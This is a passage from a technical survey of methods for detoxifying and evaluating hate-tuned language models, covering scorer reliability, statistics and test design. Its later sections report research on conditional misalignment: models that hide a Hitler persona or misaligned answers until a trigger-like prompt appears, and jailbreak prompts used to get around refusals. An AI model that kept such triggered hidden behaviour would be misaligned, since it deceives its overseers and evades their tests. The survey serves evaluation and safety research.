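In 2021 the toxic model had a clear advantage over the classifiers then available. Liu and colleagues compared their method with others, including one that used a classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal values at each step. The classifier method ran very slowly and left the share of prompts with a toxic continuation almost unchanged at 51.8%.

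Newer methods weaken that advantage. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, need only a toxicity scorer and access to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. They add small random changes to those numbers, generate a continuation for each version, and score the results. If X is the prompt's representation and Φ(X) is the toxicity of the continuation, they estimate the direction in which toxicity rises as

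$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where each U_i is a random change and μ is its size. They move X the opposite way and repeat, usually fewer than four times, until the score falls below 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias report the best balance of toxicity and fluency in most of their tests, on base models of up to eight billion parameters. Every step requires several extra continuations, however, and the method can't avoid hate that the scorer misses.

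Steering can also work without a toxic model. For its toxicity test, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) builds steering vectors from 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic samples. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates that select which internal values to change, so that harmless text stays closer to what the model would have written without steering. At the same level of toxicity, steering only where needed gave more fluent text than steering everywhere on both Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. It also preserved more of Gemma's general knowledge, while the two methods were about equal on that measure for Qwen.

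The simplest alternative is to generate a text, check it with a classifier and generate another if the first is rejected. Suppose a model writes toxic text 4.2% of the time, as GPT-2 did in the replication, and a classifier catches 90% of it with no false alarms. About 0.4% of the accepted texts would be toxic, and retries would be rare. If the model wrote toxic text 57% of the time, like the toxic GPT-2 in the task arithmetic experiment, about 12% of the accepted texts would still be toxic. A filter may therefore be enough for an ordinary model, but a hate-tuned model needs a control that changes what it tends to write.

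Labelled pairs can provide that. For example, Lee and colleagues needed no separate toxic model for their DPO experiment because they produced the toxic responses by steering GPT-2 itself. The pairs probably have to be about toxicity, because the general preference data that Li and colleagues used barely helped their clean model, lowering its ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 38.9.

All of the alternatives can also be misused. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers with sparse autoencoder features, acknowledges that the features used to reduce toxicity could also increase it. But a toxic model can produce abuse on its own, while a list of features or a classifier must first be combined with a generator.

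The subtraction methods also differ in how long they need a toxic model. DExperts needs one on every machine that generates text, for as long as the product runs. With task arithmetic, researchers can delete the toxic model after the edit, but anyone with both the original and edited weights can work out the subtracted direction. Publishing an edited version of an open model may therefore reveal much of the toxic one.

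These gains don't seem to justify building and keeping a toxic model just to reduce toxicity in an ordinary one, unless the toxic model works better than a classifier or preference pairs made from the same labelled text. But researchers who already have a hate-tuned model for another reason can test subtraction with little extra work, and the containment that model already needs would also cover the test.

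## Measuring hateful output

Nearly every result so far depends on a count of toxic or hateful outputs. To get that count, researchers choose the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, a scorer, the score at which a text counts as hateful, and a statistic to summarise the scores. Each choice can change how hateful a model appears, or how well a control appears to work, even if the model stays the same.

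### Prompts

Neutral prompts show what a model writes when the prompt doesn't encourage abuse. The most neutral test uses no prompt, and Gehman and colleagues included one for GPT-2. Their main collection, RealToxicityPrompts, is less neutral than its labels suggest. It consists of the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. The researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, so half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did. At least a third of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts must therefore come from toxic sentences, and many of them may lead towards a toxic ending.

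Provocative prompts are toxic, so they mainly test whether a model imitates its prompt. A model can look several times worse on them than on other prompts, as did the copy of Gemma-2B that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset.

The prompts in a general toxicity test may rarely mention any group, so a study of hate speech also needs prompts about groups. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used six short prompts for each of 34 groups, three negative and three positive or neutral. Each group also needs enough outputs for comparison. With 100 independent outputs per group and a hateful rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which would hide many differences between groups.

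SORRY-Bench tests whether a model complies with direct requests that it should refuse. Its 440 requests cover 44 kinds of harm, some of them forms of hate speech. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark on small models tuned on harmless data and also used Perspective to score the toxicity of answers to the hate speech requests. An answer could comply without being toxic. In one case, two models both counted as having fulfilled a request for insults, but one answer scored 0.04 for toxicity and the other 0.90. The average toxicity of the tuned Llama model's answers changed little as it complied more often.

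Testing whether a control has only hidden the behaviour also takes prompts that resemble the training data.

### Samples per prompt

A model can give a harmless continuation the first time and a hateful one the next, so researchers usually sample several. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 per prompt and introduced two statistics that later studies adopted. If s_ij is the toxicity score of continuation j for prompt i, and there are N prompts with k continuations each, then

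$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le k} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j\le k} s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first statistic averages each prompt's worst score across all prompts. The second is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

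Suppose that four continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and four continuations of another score 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.7 and 0.4, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.55. The toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. But only one of the eight continuations is toxic, and the average score across all eight is 0.30.

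Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of continuations sampled, because each extra one is another chance to get a more toxic result. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. If each continuation independently has the same chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability over k continuations is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows the effect of a control that halves p from 2% to 1%.

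| Continuations per prompt | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% |

The control halves toxicity when there is one continuation per prompt. With 100 continuations, the statistic falls by only about a quarter, although the control has the same effect on each one.

The toxicity probability depends on both the amount of toxic text and its distribution across prompts. If 2% of prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did, the probability would be 2% for any number of samples. Also reporting the share of continuations that are toxic would let readers tell whether toxic text is concentrated in a few prompts or spread across many.

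Unequal sampling may have affected a comparison in the original study. One control, which adjusted GPT-2's internal values during generation, was so slow that Gehman and colleagues took only ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 17%, compared with 23% for further training on non-toxic text. If every prompt had the same chance of a toxic continuation, 17% after ten samples would become 37% after 25. The true figure would be lower because prompts differ, but unless the researchers adjusted for the unequal sampling, the slow method may not have reduced toxicity more than further training did.

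Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token, can also affect the results. Hawkins and colleagues ran their tests at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Fraser and colleagues found that their tuned Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at zero, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference.

### Perspective and its closure

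Researchers have usually scored hateful output with Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It was free, fast and easy to use. But it scores each text without its context and, according to the paper, processes only the first 501 characters, so it would miss abuse later in a long answer.

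Perspective's scores are also easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability in such a set, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 5% of a model's output is toxic, the same score gives odds of 9 × 5/95, or a probability of about 32%.

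Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw said it would handle requests for access only until February 2026 and would not help users move to another tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective. A rate measured with a different classifier won't be comparable with the 48% that Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-2, even if both are called toxicity probability.

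Older Perspective scores aren't fully comparable with each other because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. If researchers scored a hate-tuned model one year and its controlled version the next, part of the difference could come from changes to the scorer.

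Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A new classifier can score the same texts, which would show where it is stricter or more lenient than Perspective. The archive has no scores for text that models write later, so a better way to compare old and new models is by scoring the outputs of both with the same current tool. This is easy for GPT-2, whose weights are still available, and possible for any study that kept its outputs.

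Perspective's closure may also end a circular practice. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to select non-toxic documents for further training and then to score the resulting model. If Perspective fails to detect polite contempt, the selected documents can contain it, the model can learn it, and the final score won't reflect it. A second scorer trained on different data would help reveal this.

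### Other scorers

The available replacements have different weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its categories are fixed, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change which model the service's general name refers to. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of that risk by requesting a dated version, but researchers who do this still depend on OpenAI to keep that version running.

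Detoxify is open source, so a research group can keep a copy and get the same scores years later. But its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so its definition of toxicity is largely the same as Perspective's. According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy. A researcher can give them a definition of hate speech that fits the study, but the results then depend on its exact wording.

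A general LLM judge offers the same flexibility. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 texts that people had already labelled, and its labels matched the human ones for 86.4% of them. It correctly identified 91.8% of the hateful texts but also labelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless ones (about 18%) as hateful. Its performance also differed between target groups, with an F1 score of 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people.

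Researchers judge the other scorers against human raters, but human raters also disagree with each other. Shen and colleagues had two researchers label each text and a third settle disagreements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.961 for text by GPT-4 but only 0.610 for text by OPT, a weaker base model from Meta. GPT-5-mini also disagreed with the human labels most often on OPT's text, in 28.9% of cases.

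Automated scorers may be less reliable on text from hate-tuned models because that text may be incoherent. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement, they agreed with it on 88 of 100 human-written documents but only 80 of 100 GPT-2 texts. Researchers should therefore check their scorer on text from the models they are testing, with at least two people labelling each text independently.

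### Detecting hate written by language models

Hate speech detectors are usually trained on posts by people, so they may not work on text from language models. HateBench, by Shen and colleagues, tests eight detectors on such text. It draws on 11,016 answers from six language models, some of them obtained with prompts designed to get around refusals. Removing the refusals left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts.

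The table gives their results. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that a detector flagged, follows from their published precision and recall. The last column gives the accuracy that Becker and colleagues measured when they repeated the test on the same texts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 8.5% | 0.866 | 0.859 |
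| OpenAI Moderation | 0.807 | 0.896 | 18.6% | 0.852 | 0.832 |
| LFTW | 0.793 | 0.845 | 19.1% | 0.825 | 0.826 |
| Perspective | 0.774 | 0.867 | 22.0% | 0.821 | 0.820 |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 31.0% | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 28.4% | 0.782 | 0.791 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 29.7% | 0.755 | 0.724 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 29.5% | 0.731 | 0.801 |

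The best detectors were correct about 85% of the time. Most did better on this collection than on human-written posts, so they were still useful for text by language models despite being trained on human writing.

The detectors' precision would be much lower in most experiments than on HateBench, where nearly half of the texts are hateful. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers from a model are hateful. TweetHate would catch about 4 of them, but at a false alarm rate of 8.5% it would also flag about 8 harmless answers, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be hateful. HateBench's harmless texts all concern groups and often contain swearing, so the false alarm rate should be lower on recipes or computer code, but a study has to measure it.

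Shen and colleagues also found that detectors did worse on text from a newer model. Perspective's F1 score was 0.878 on text by GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text by GPT-4. Much of the decline came from false alarms, since Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Not all detectors declined this much, as TweetHate's F1 score only fell from 0.840 to 0.824.

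Six of the eight accuracies in the repeated test were within 0.02 of the originals. The F1 scores differ more, but part of the difference seems to come from how the two teams calculated them. LFTW had the same precision and recall in both studies, yet its F1 was 0.825 in the first and 0.818 in the second. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, while 0.818 matches the score for hateful text alone.

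Becker and colleagues also built a new collection with nine language models. GPT-3.5, which had written 1,079 hateful texts in the first study, now wrote 455. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS wrote none, even with the prompts that had got round refusals before. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the most, at 1,253. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. For GPT-5-nano, this can only mean more false alarms, because the collection contains no hateful text from that model for a detector to miss.

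GPT-5-mini labelled the new collection, which may have affected the counts. OPT's hateful texts rose from 310 to 742 and its refusals fell from 703 to 24, although the researchers used the same version of the model. A change in labelling is more likely to explain this than a change in OPT. OpenAI's latest moderation service also scored best on the new collection. Becker and colleagues suspect that this is because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini. If a judge and a detector make the same mistakes, agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy.

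### HateCheck and ToxiGen

HateCheck shows which kinds of text a hate speech detector gets wrong, which a single accuracy figure can't do. Its 3,728 short English test cases fall into 29 groups that each test one ability, such as recognising a threat or handling a negated statement. A detector that passes every test of slurs but fails the tests of implied hate is likely to underestimate the hatefulness of a model that has only learned to avoid slurs. Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck to find weaknesses, so a good result doesn't guarantee good performance on longer or less tidy text.

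ToxiGen covers implied hate in more depth. It contains both demeaning and harmless statements about minority groups. The demeaning ones rarely use slurs, so a detector that relies on offensive vocabulary will miss many of them. A detector that reacts to the names of groups will flag the harmless ones.

ToxiGen also serves as a source of prompts, as it did in the experiments with DExperts and with 4chan text in pretraining. If a scorer does badly on ToxiGen's statements, a low toxicity rate on ToxiGen's prompts may only mean that the scorer missed hateful output. A study that uses ToxiGen for prompts should therefore first report how well its scorer classifies ToxiGen's statements.

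### Changing only the named group

A scorer may also apply different standards to different groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with 421 HateCheck sentence templates, each with a version for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the name of the group changes, so the correct label is the same for all seven versions.

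They asked four language models to label each sentence and give a reason. All four looked excellent overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\ne g}e_{th}\right)$$

e_tg is 1 if the model labels template t wrongly for group g and 0 otherwise, and T is the set of templates. The formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for group g. If a model misses 10% of the hateful sentences about one group and 2% of the same sentences about the others, the excess is 8 percentage points.

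The excess miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 points in Hy4 Preview, 4.4 points in DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points in GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two such sentences. Hy4 Preview also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points.

The models' stated reasons changed along with the labels. Hy4 missed 30 hateful templates about women that it labelled correctly for other groups. In 22 of them, its explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on people for a protected characteristic. The difference in labels does not depend on these explanations, which may not reflect what determined the model's answers and which Wang and Song sorted by searching for set phrases.

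Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not eliminate the excess for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, and chance could explain either change. For immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its explanations cited the omission. Researchers who write a policy for an LLM judge should therefore name every group in their study and test the judge on each one.

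Some of the apparent bias came from the test set, HateCheck. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but the excess over other groups fell to 3.6 points when Wang and Song compared only identical templates. Most of the false alarms involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such cases for only some groups.

In 26 cases, all four models disagreed with HateCheck's label. Of these, 24 contained abuse of individuals or of people who don't belong to a protected group, which the models labeled as hate speech but HateCheck does not. A majority vote among several LLM judges wouldn't correct this kind of error, because they all use a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's.

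Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers on short English templates, so the size of the gaps may differ for other models and kinds of text. But if the judge had Hy4's gap, a control that merely redirected abuse from religious groups to women would appear to reduce hate slightly, even though the amount hadn't changed.

### Thresholds and denominators

Most scorers return a number, so researchers have to choose the score at which text counts as hateful. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 on Perspective's scale, and Hartmann and colleagues found other studies that used 0.7, often without explaining why. The choice can change the result. Suppose a control lowers the score of every toxic answer from 0.55 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, all of these answers count as toxic before the control and none do after it. With a threshold of 0.4 they all still count as toxic afterward, and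 with 0.7 none counted as toxic in the first place.

Some scorers are more sensitive to the choice of threshold than others. Becker and colleagues found that the F1 scores of TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. Perspective and OpenAI scored best in a narrower range, while the scores of HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain dropped sharply as the threshold moved away from its best setting.

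The threshold that works best overall can work badly on text about a particular group. With thresholds chosen to maximise F1, most of the detectors flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including positive statements by speakers who said they were gay. The problem didn't appear in the original study's results, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to the thresholds. Researchers should choose a threshold on separate labelled text before they see the controlled model's scores, and report results at a few other thresholds.

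Evaluators also have to decide whether to count refusals in the total. Across the two HateBench studies, GPT-3.5's hateful answers fell from 59% to 25% of all 1,836 prompts, but only from 72% to 57% of the answers that weren't refusals. The first measure is closer to what users would encounter, and the second shows how often the model is hateful when it agrees to answer. A control that only makes a model refuse more often could greatly reduce the first figure without changing the second. Incoherent answers need their own category for the same reason.

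### Correcting for the scorer's errors

If researchers know how often a classifier is wrong, they can estimate the true rate of hateful text from the rate at which it flags text. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches, and f the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. The flag rate p combines correct and false flags, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

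$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

The second equation is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hate and wrongly flags 2% of other text. It flags 12% of a hate-tuned model's outputs and 4% of the controlled model's. The estimated true rates are

$$\frac{0.12-0.02}{0.80-0.02}\approx 12.8\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.04-0.02}{0.80-0.02}\approx 2.6\%$$

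The flag rate fell by two thirds, but half of the remaining flags were false alarms. Correcting for false alarms gives a larger drop of 80%, so the correction has so far made the control look more effective.

The calculation assumes that the classifier detects the same share of hate from both models. A control that removes slurs but leaves polite contempt would break that assumption. If the classifier detects only 40% of the remaining hate, the second estimate becomes 0.02 / 0.38, or about 5.3%. The estimated fall is then 59% instead of 80%, although the flag rates are the same.

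*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a calibration set, a sample of texts that people have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one calibration set for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. In an experiment on hateful output, people should therefore label a separate sample from each model, including the controlled one.

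The calibration sample may have to be large, especially for estimating the false alarm rate, f. If f were 1% instead of 2%, the first estimate for the controlled model would be 3.8% instead of 2.6%, and if f were 3%, it would be 1.3%. Suppose people label 200 harmless texts and find four false alarms. The measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%. If f were 4% or more, the estimated rate of hateful text would be zero or negative.

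The formula also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. Random variation in the flag rate affects the corrected estimate about twice as much when the classifier catches 40% of hate as when it catches 80%. If a classifier flags nothing, no correction can recover what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, reports that an LLM judge checking automated transactions flagged none of the 23 faults that people confirmed in one batch.

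Another estimator starts with the hateful rate that people found in a sample. In its simplest form, it adds the classifier's flag rate on all outputs and subtracts its flag rate on that sample. Suppose people judge 5% of a sample from the controlled model to be hateful, and the classifier flags 3% of the sample and 4% of all the outputs. The estimate is 5 + (4 − 3), or 6%. Since people label outputs from the model under test, this method doesn't assume that the classifier works equally well on another model.

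### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect scorer, repeating the experiment would give different results. A model that samples its answers writes something different each time. Fine-tuning is also partly random. The order of the training examples, for instance, depends on a number called the random seed.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of harmless instructions. They trained each combination with five seeds to measure variation between training runs, and tested some of the models five times without retraining to measure variation between tests. Repeated tests of the same model gave different rates of compliance, and the rates usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model refused a request to write abuse about foreign students and criticised the user for making it, but complied when given the same request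 again.

Changing only the training seed sometimes produced large gaps. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A reader comparing a hate-tuned model with a controlled one might mistake a nine-point gap like this for an effect of the control.

The number of runs a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. To describe one finished model that others can download, researchers can repeat the generation and scoring, say five times, and report the range. To claim that a training method makes models less hateful, they have to train several models with the method and several without it, because repeated tests of one model can't show how much another model trained the same way would differ.

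Fraser and colleagues don't set a minimum number of seeds, but their worst case gives a rough guide. The highest and lowest of its five results were nine points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about four points. The difference between the averages of two sets of models would then have a margin of error of about nine points with three seeds per set, six with five and four with ten. Three seeds would be enough to confirm the fall from 30% to 6% in the invented example at the start. For smaller effects, five seeds is a sensible minimum for each fine-tuned model, including the neutral-tuned one, whose results also vary between seeds.

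Sampling more continuations per prompt is not a substitute for using more prompts. Twenty-five continuations of each of 100 prompts give 2,500 texts, but texts from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts, because treating the texts as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

Detecting very small effects takes many more runs. Wehner and Fritz measured a three-point fall with their penalty. If results vary as much as those of the most variable Llama model, distinguishing that fall from chance would take about 15 runs with the penalty and 15 without it.

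## Testing whether a control holds and what it damages

With enough training runs and a carefully checked scorer, researchers can show that a controlled model writes less hate on a given set of prompts. They need separate tests to find out what it writes on prompts that resemble the abusive text it learned from, and whether it has become worse at discussing the people hate speech targets.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

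A control can suppress misaligned answers to ordinary questions and still leave them easy to bring back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed this for three controls: mixing benign examples into the harmful training data, training further on benign examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made misaligned answers rare on the eight open-ended questions that most studies use. But misaligned answers returned when the researchers altered the prompts to resemble the training data, an effect they call conditional misalignment. These answers went well beyond the harm in that data, with models trained to write insecure code giving dangerous advice and endorsing extreme views.

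In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe, then asked it questions in matched pairs. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For a question about how to make money quickly, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the versions that didn't mention fishing or the maritime industry, even when only a tenth of the recipes were poisonous.

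The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Without any cue, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with the coding cue | GPT-4.1, with the coding cue |
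|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training mixture barely changed GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

Further training on benign examples worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and about ten times as high, at 0.41%, with the coding cue. They tested three models on eight questions, with 100 answers to each, so the 0.41% is a rough estimate based on about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none with the same cue. In the model they examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The pattern also appeared with a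 second set of benign examples and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training changes both a model's general behaviour and how it behaves in particular contexts. Training on ordinary chat makes abuse less likely after an ordinary question, but it includes few prompts that resemble the harmful data, so it does little to change how the model responds to those prompts. A hate-tuned model could therefore answer recipe requests politely and still continue a forum thread with abuse.

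### Inoculation and the Hitler persona

After inoculation prompting, the most obvious cue to test is the request in the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset designed to give a model a hidden persona. It contains about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, so the tests below include it.

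Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten copies by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Four of these never gave the name, and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. Inoculation failed in one copy, which the researchers left out of the rest of the analysis. When they added the same instruction to the test prompt, the remaining copies gave the name nearly 100% of the time. Copies trained without inoculation never gave it under that instruction, so the inoculated training must have linked the instruction to the name.

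Other instructions also brought the persona back, though unpredictably. When asked to be funny when roleplaying, some inoculated copies never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A second set of copies, inoculated with a request to answer as a famous person from the twentieth century might, adopted the persona only when given that request or a close paraphrase. But some prompts that did not bring back the name still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 2% to as much as 13%, so a test that only asked the model's name would have missed this increase.

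After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 could still be made to give misaligned answers by instructions that a user might give innocently. The model had been trained on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant. It then gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest or to seek the truth, and did so especially often when told to speak bluntly without worrying about causing offence. These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code. The instruction to speak bluntly matters most for hate speech, because bluntness is also typical of the forums from which hateful corpora come.

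The earlier finding that training on insecure code is harmless when the code is presented as educational also needs qualifying. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers framed the questions as preparation for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Two changes to the training data weakened the effect in experiments with deliberately wrong trivia answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its later answers were misaligned under the training request, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the other model's written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Part of that fall may come from formatting, since the rate was only 6.3% when the reasoning was removed but its empty markers were kept. Training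 a model on its own answers would be hard for hate speech, because most instruction-tuned models refuse to write it.

### The test a hate study would need

These experiments show that common controls can leave behind behaviour that is tied to its training context. They don't show how often this happens with hate speech, because neither dataset is a hate corpus. The insecure code contains no abuse, and the Hitler questions consist mostly of biographical details that would be harmless on their own.

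The paired recipe questions are a good model for finding out. A researcher could write each test question with and without three features of the forum:

- Its topics, such as a question about immigration policy in place of one about road repairs.
- Its format, such as a reply to a quoted line in a thread in place of a single question.
- Its tone, such as blunt slang in place of polite prose.

Including or omitting each of the three features gives eight versions of each question, which would show whether one feature is enough or several have to occur together. The prompts should contain no abuse, because even ordinary models tend to imitate it.

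Inoffensive cues might also make any model slightly more hateful, so a neutral-tuned model, trained on harmless posts from the same kind of forum, should get the same prompts. If c is the controlled model's rate of hateful output and n is the neutral-tuned model's, the extra effect of a cue is

$$D = (c_{\text{cue}} - c_{\text{plain}}) - (n_{\text{cue}} - n_{\text{plain}})$$

Suppose putting a question in a thread raises the controlled model's rate of hateful output from 0.5% to 9% and the neutral-tuned model's from 0.5% to 3%. The thread adds 8.5 points in the first model and 2.5 in the second, so the format alone doesn't explain 6 of the first model's 8.5 points.

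A model that has been through inoculation also needs to be tested on the exact training request, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and instructions that share only a few words with it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran a wider test of this kind, measuring the unwanted trait under several families of prompts that didn't ask for it, including some absent from training, and reporting explicit requests separately. Their stratified method did about as well as training on entirely clean data under the standard assistant prompt, but worse when averaged over all the prompts that didn't ask for the trait.

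Researchers who trained the model can write these prompts because they know what was in the corpus, but someone who downloads a model of unknown origin would have to guess, which could be hard. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately tied an unwanted trait to a request combined with a password, even the most effective wrong password elicited the trait much less than the right one.

### What a clean result can rule out

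Suppose that a controlled model gives 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, and none is hateful. The true rate could still be above zero. If each answer independently has a chance r of being hateful, the chance of seeing none in 800 is (1 − r)^800. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^{800} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/800} \approx 0.37\%$$

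Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives almost the same figure. The table shows how often a test of this size would miss hateful output altogether.

| True rate of hateful answers | Chance of none in 800 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.41% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.03% |

A model with the 0.41% rate that GPT-4o retained under the coding cue would pass about one 800-answer test in 25, even if the test included the cue. Lowering the 95% upper limit on the rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a flag. This limit holds only if the scorer misses nothing. If it catches only 40% of hateful text, 800 answers without a flag leave an upper limit of about 0.93%.

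More answers can narrow the estimate only for the prompts in the test. If a model is hateful in 20% of its answers to prompts that resemble forum threads and never otherwise, a million plain questions will all come back clean. The rate that users see depends on the share q of their prompts that contain the cue:

$$r_{\text{use}} = q\,r_{\text{cue}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{plain}}$$

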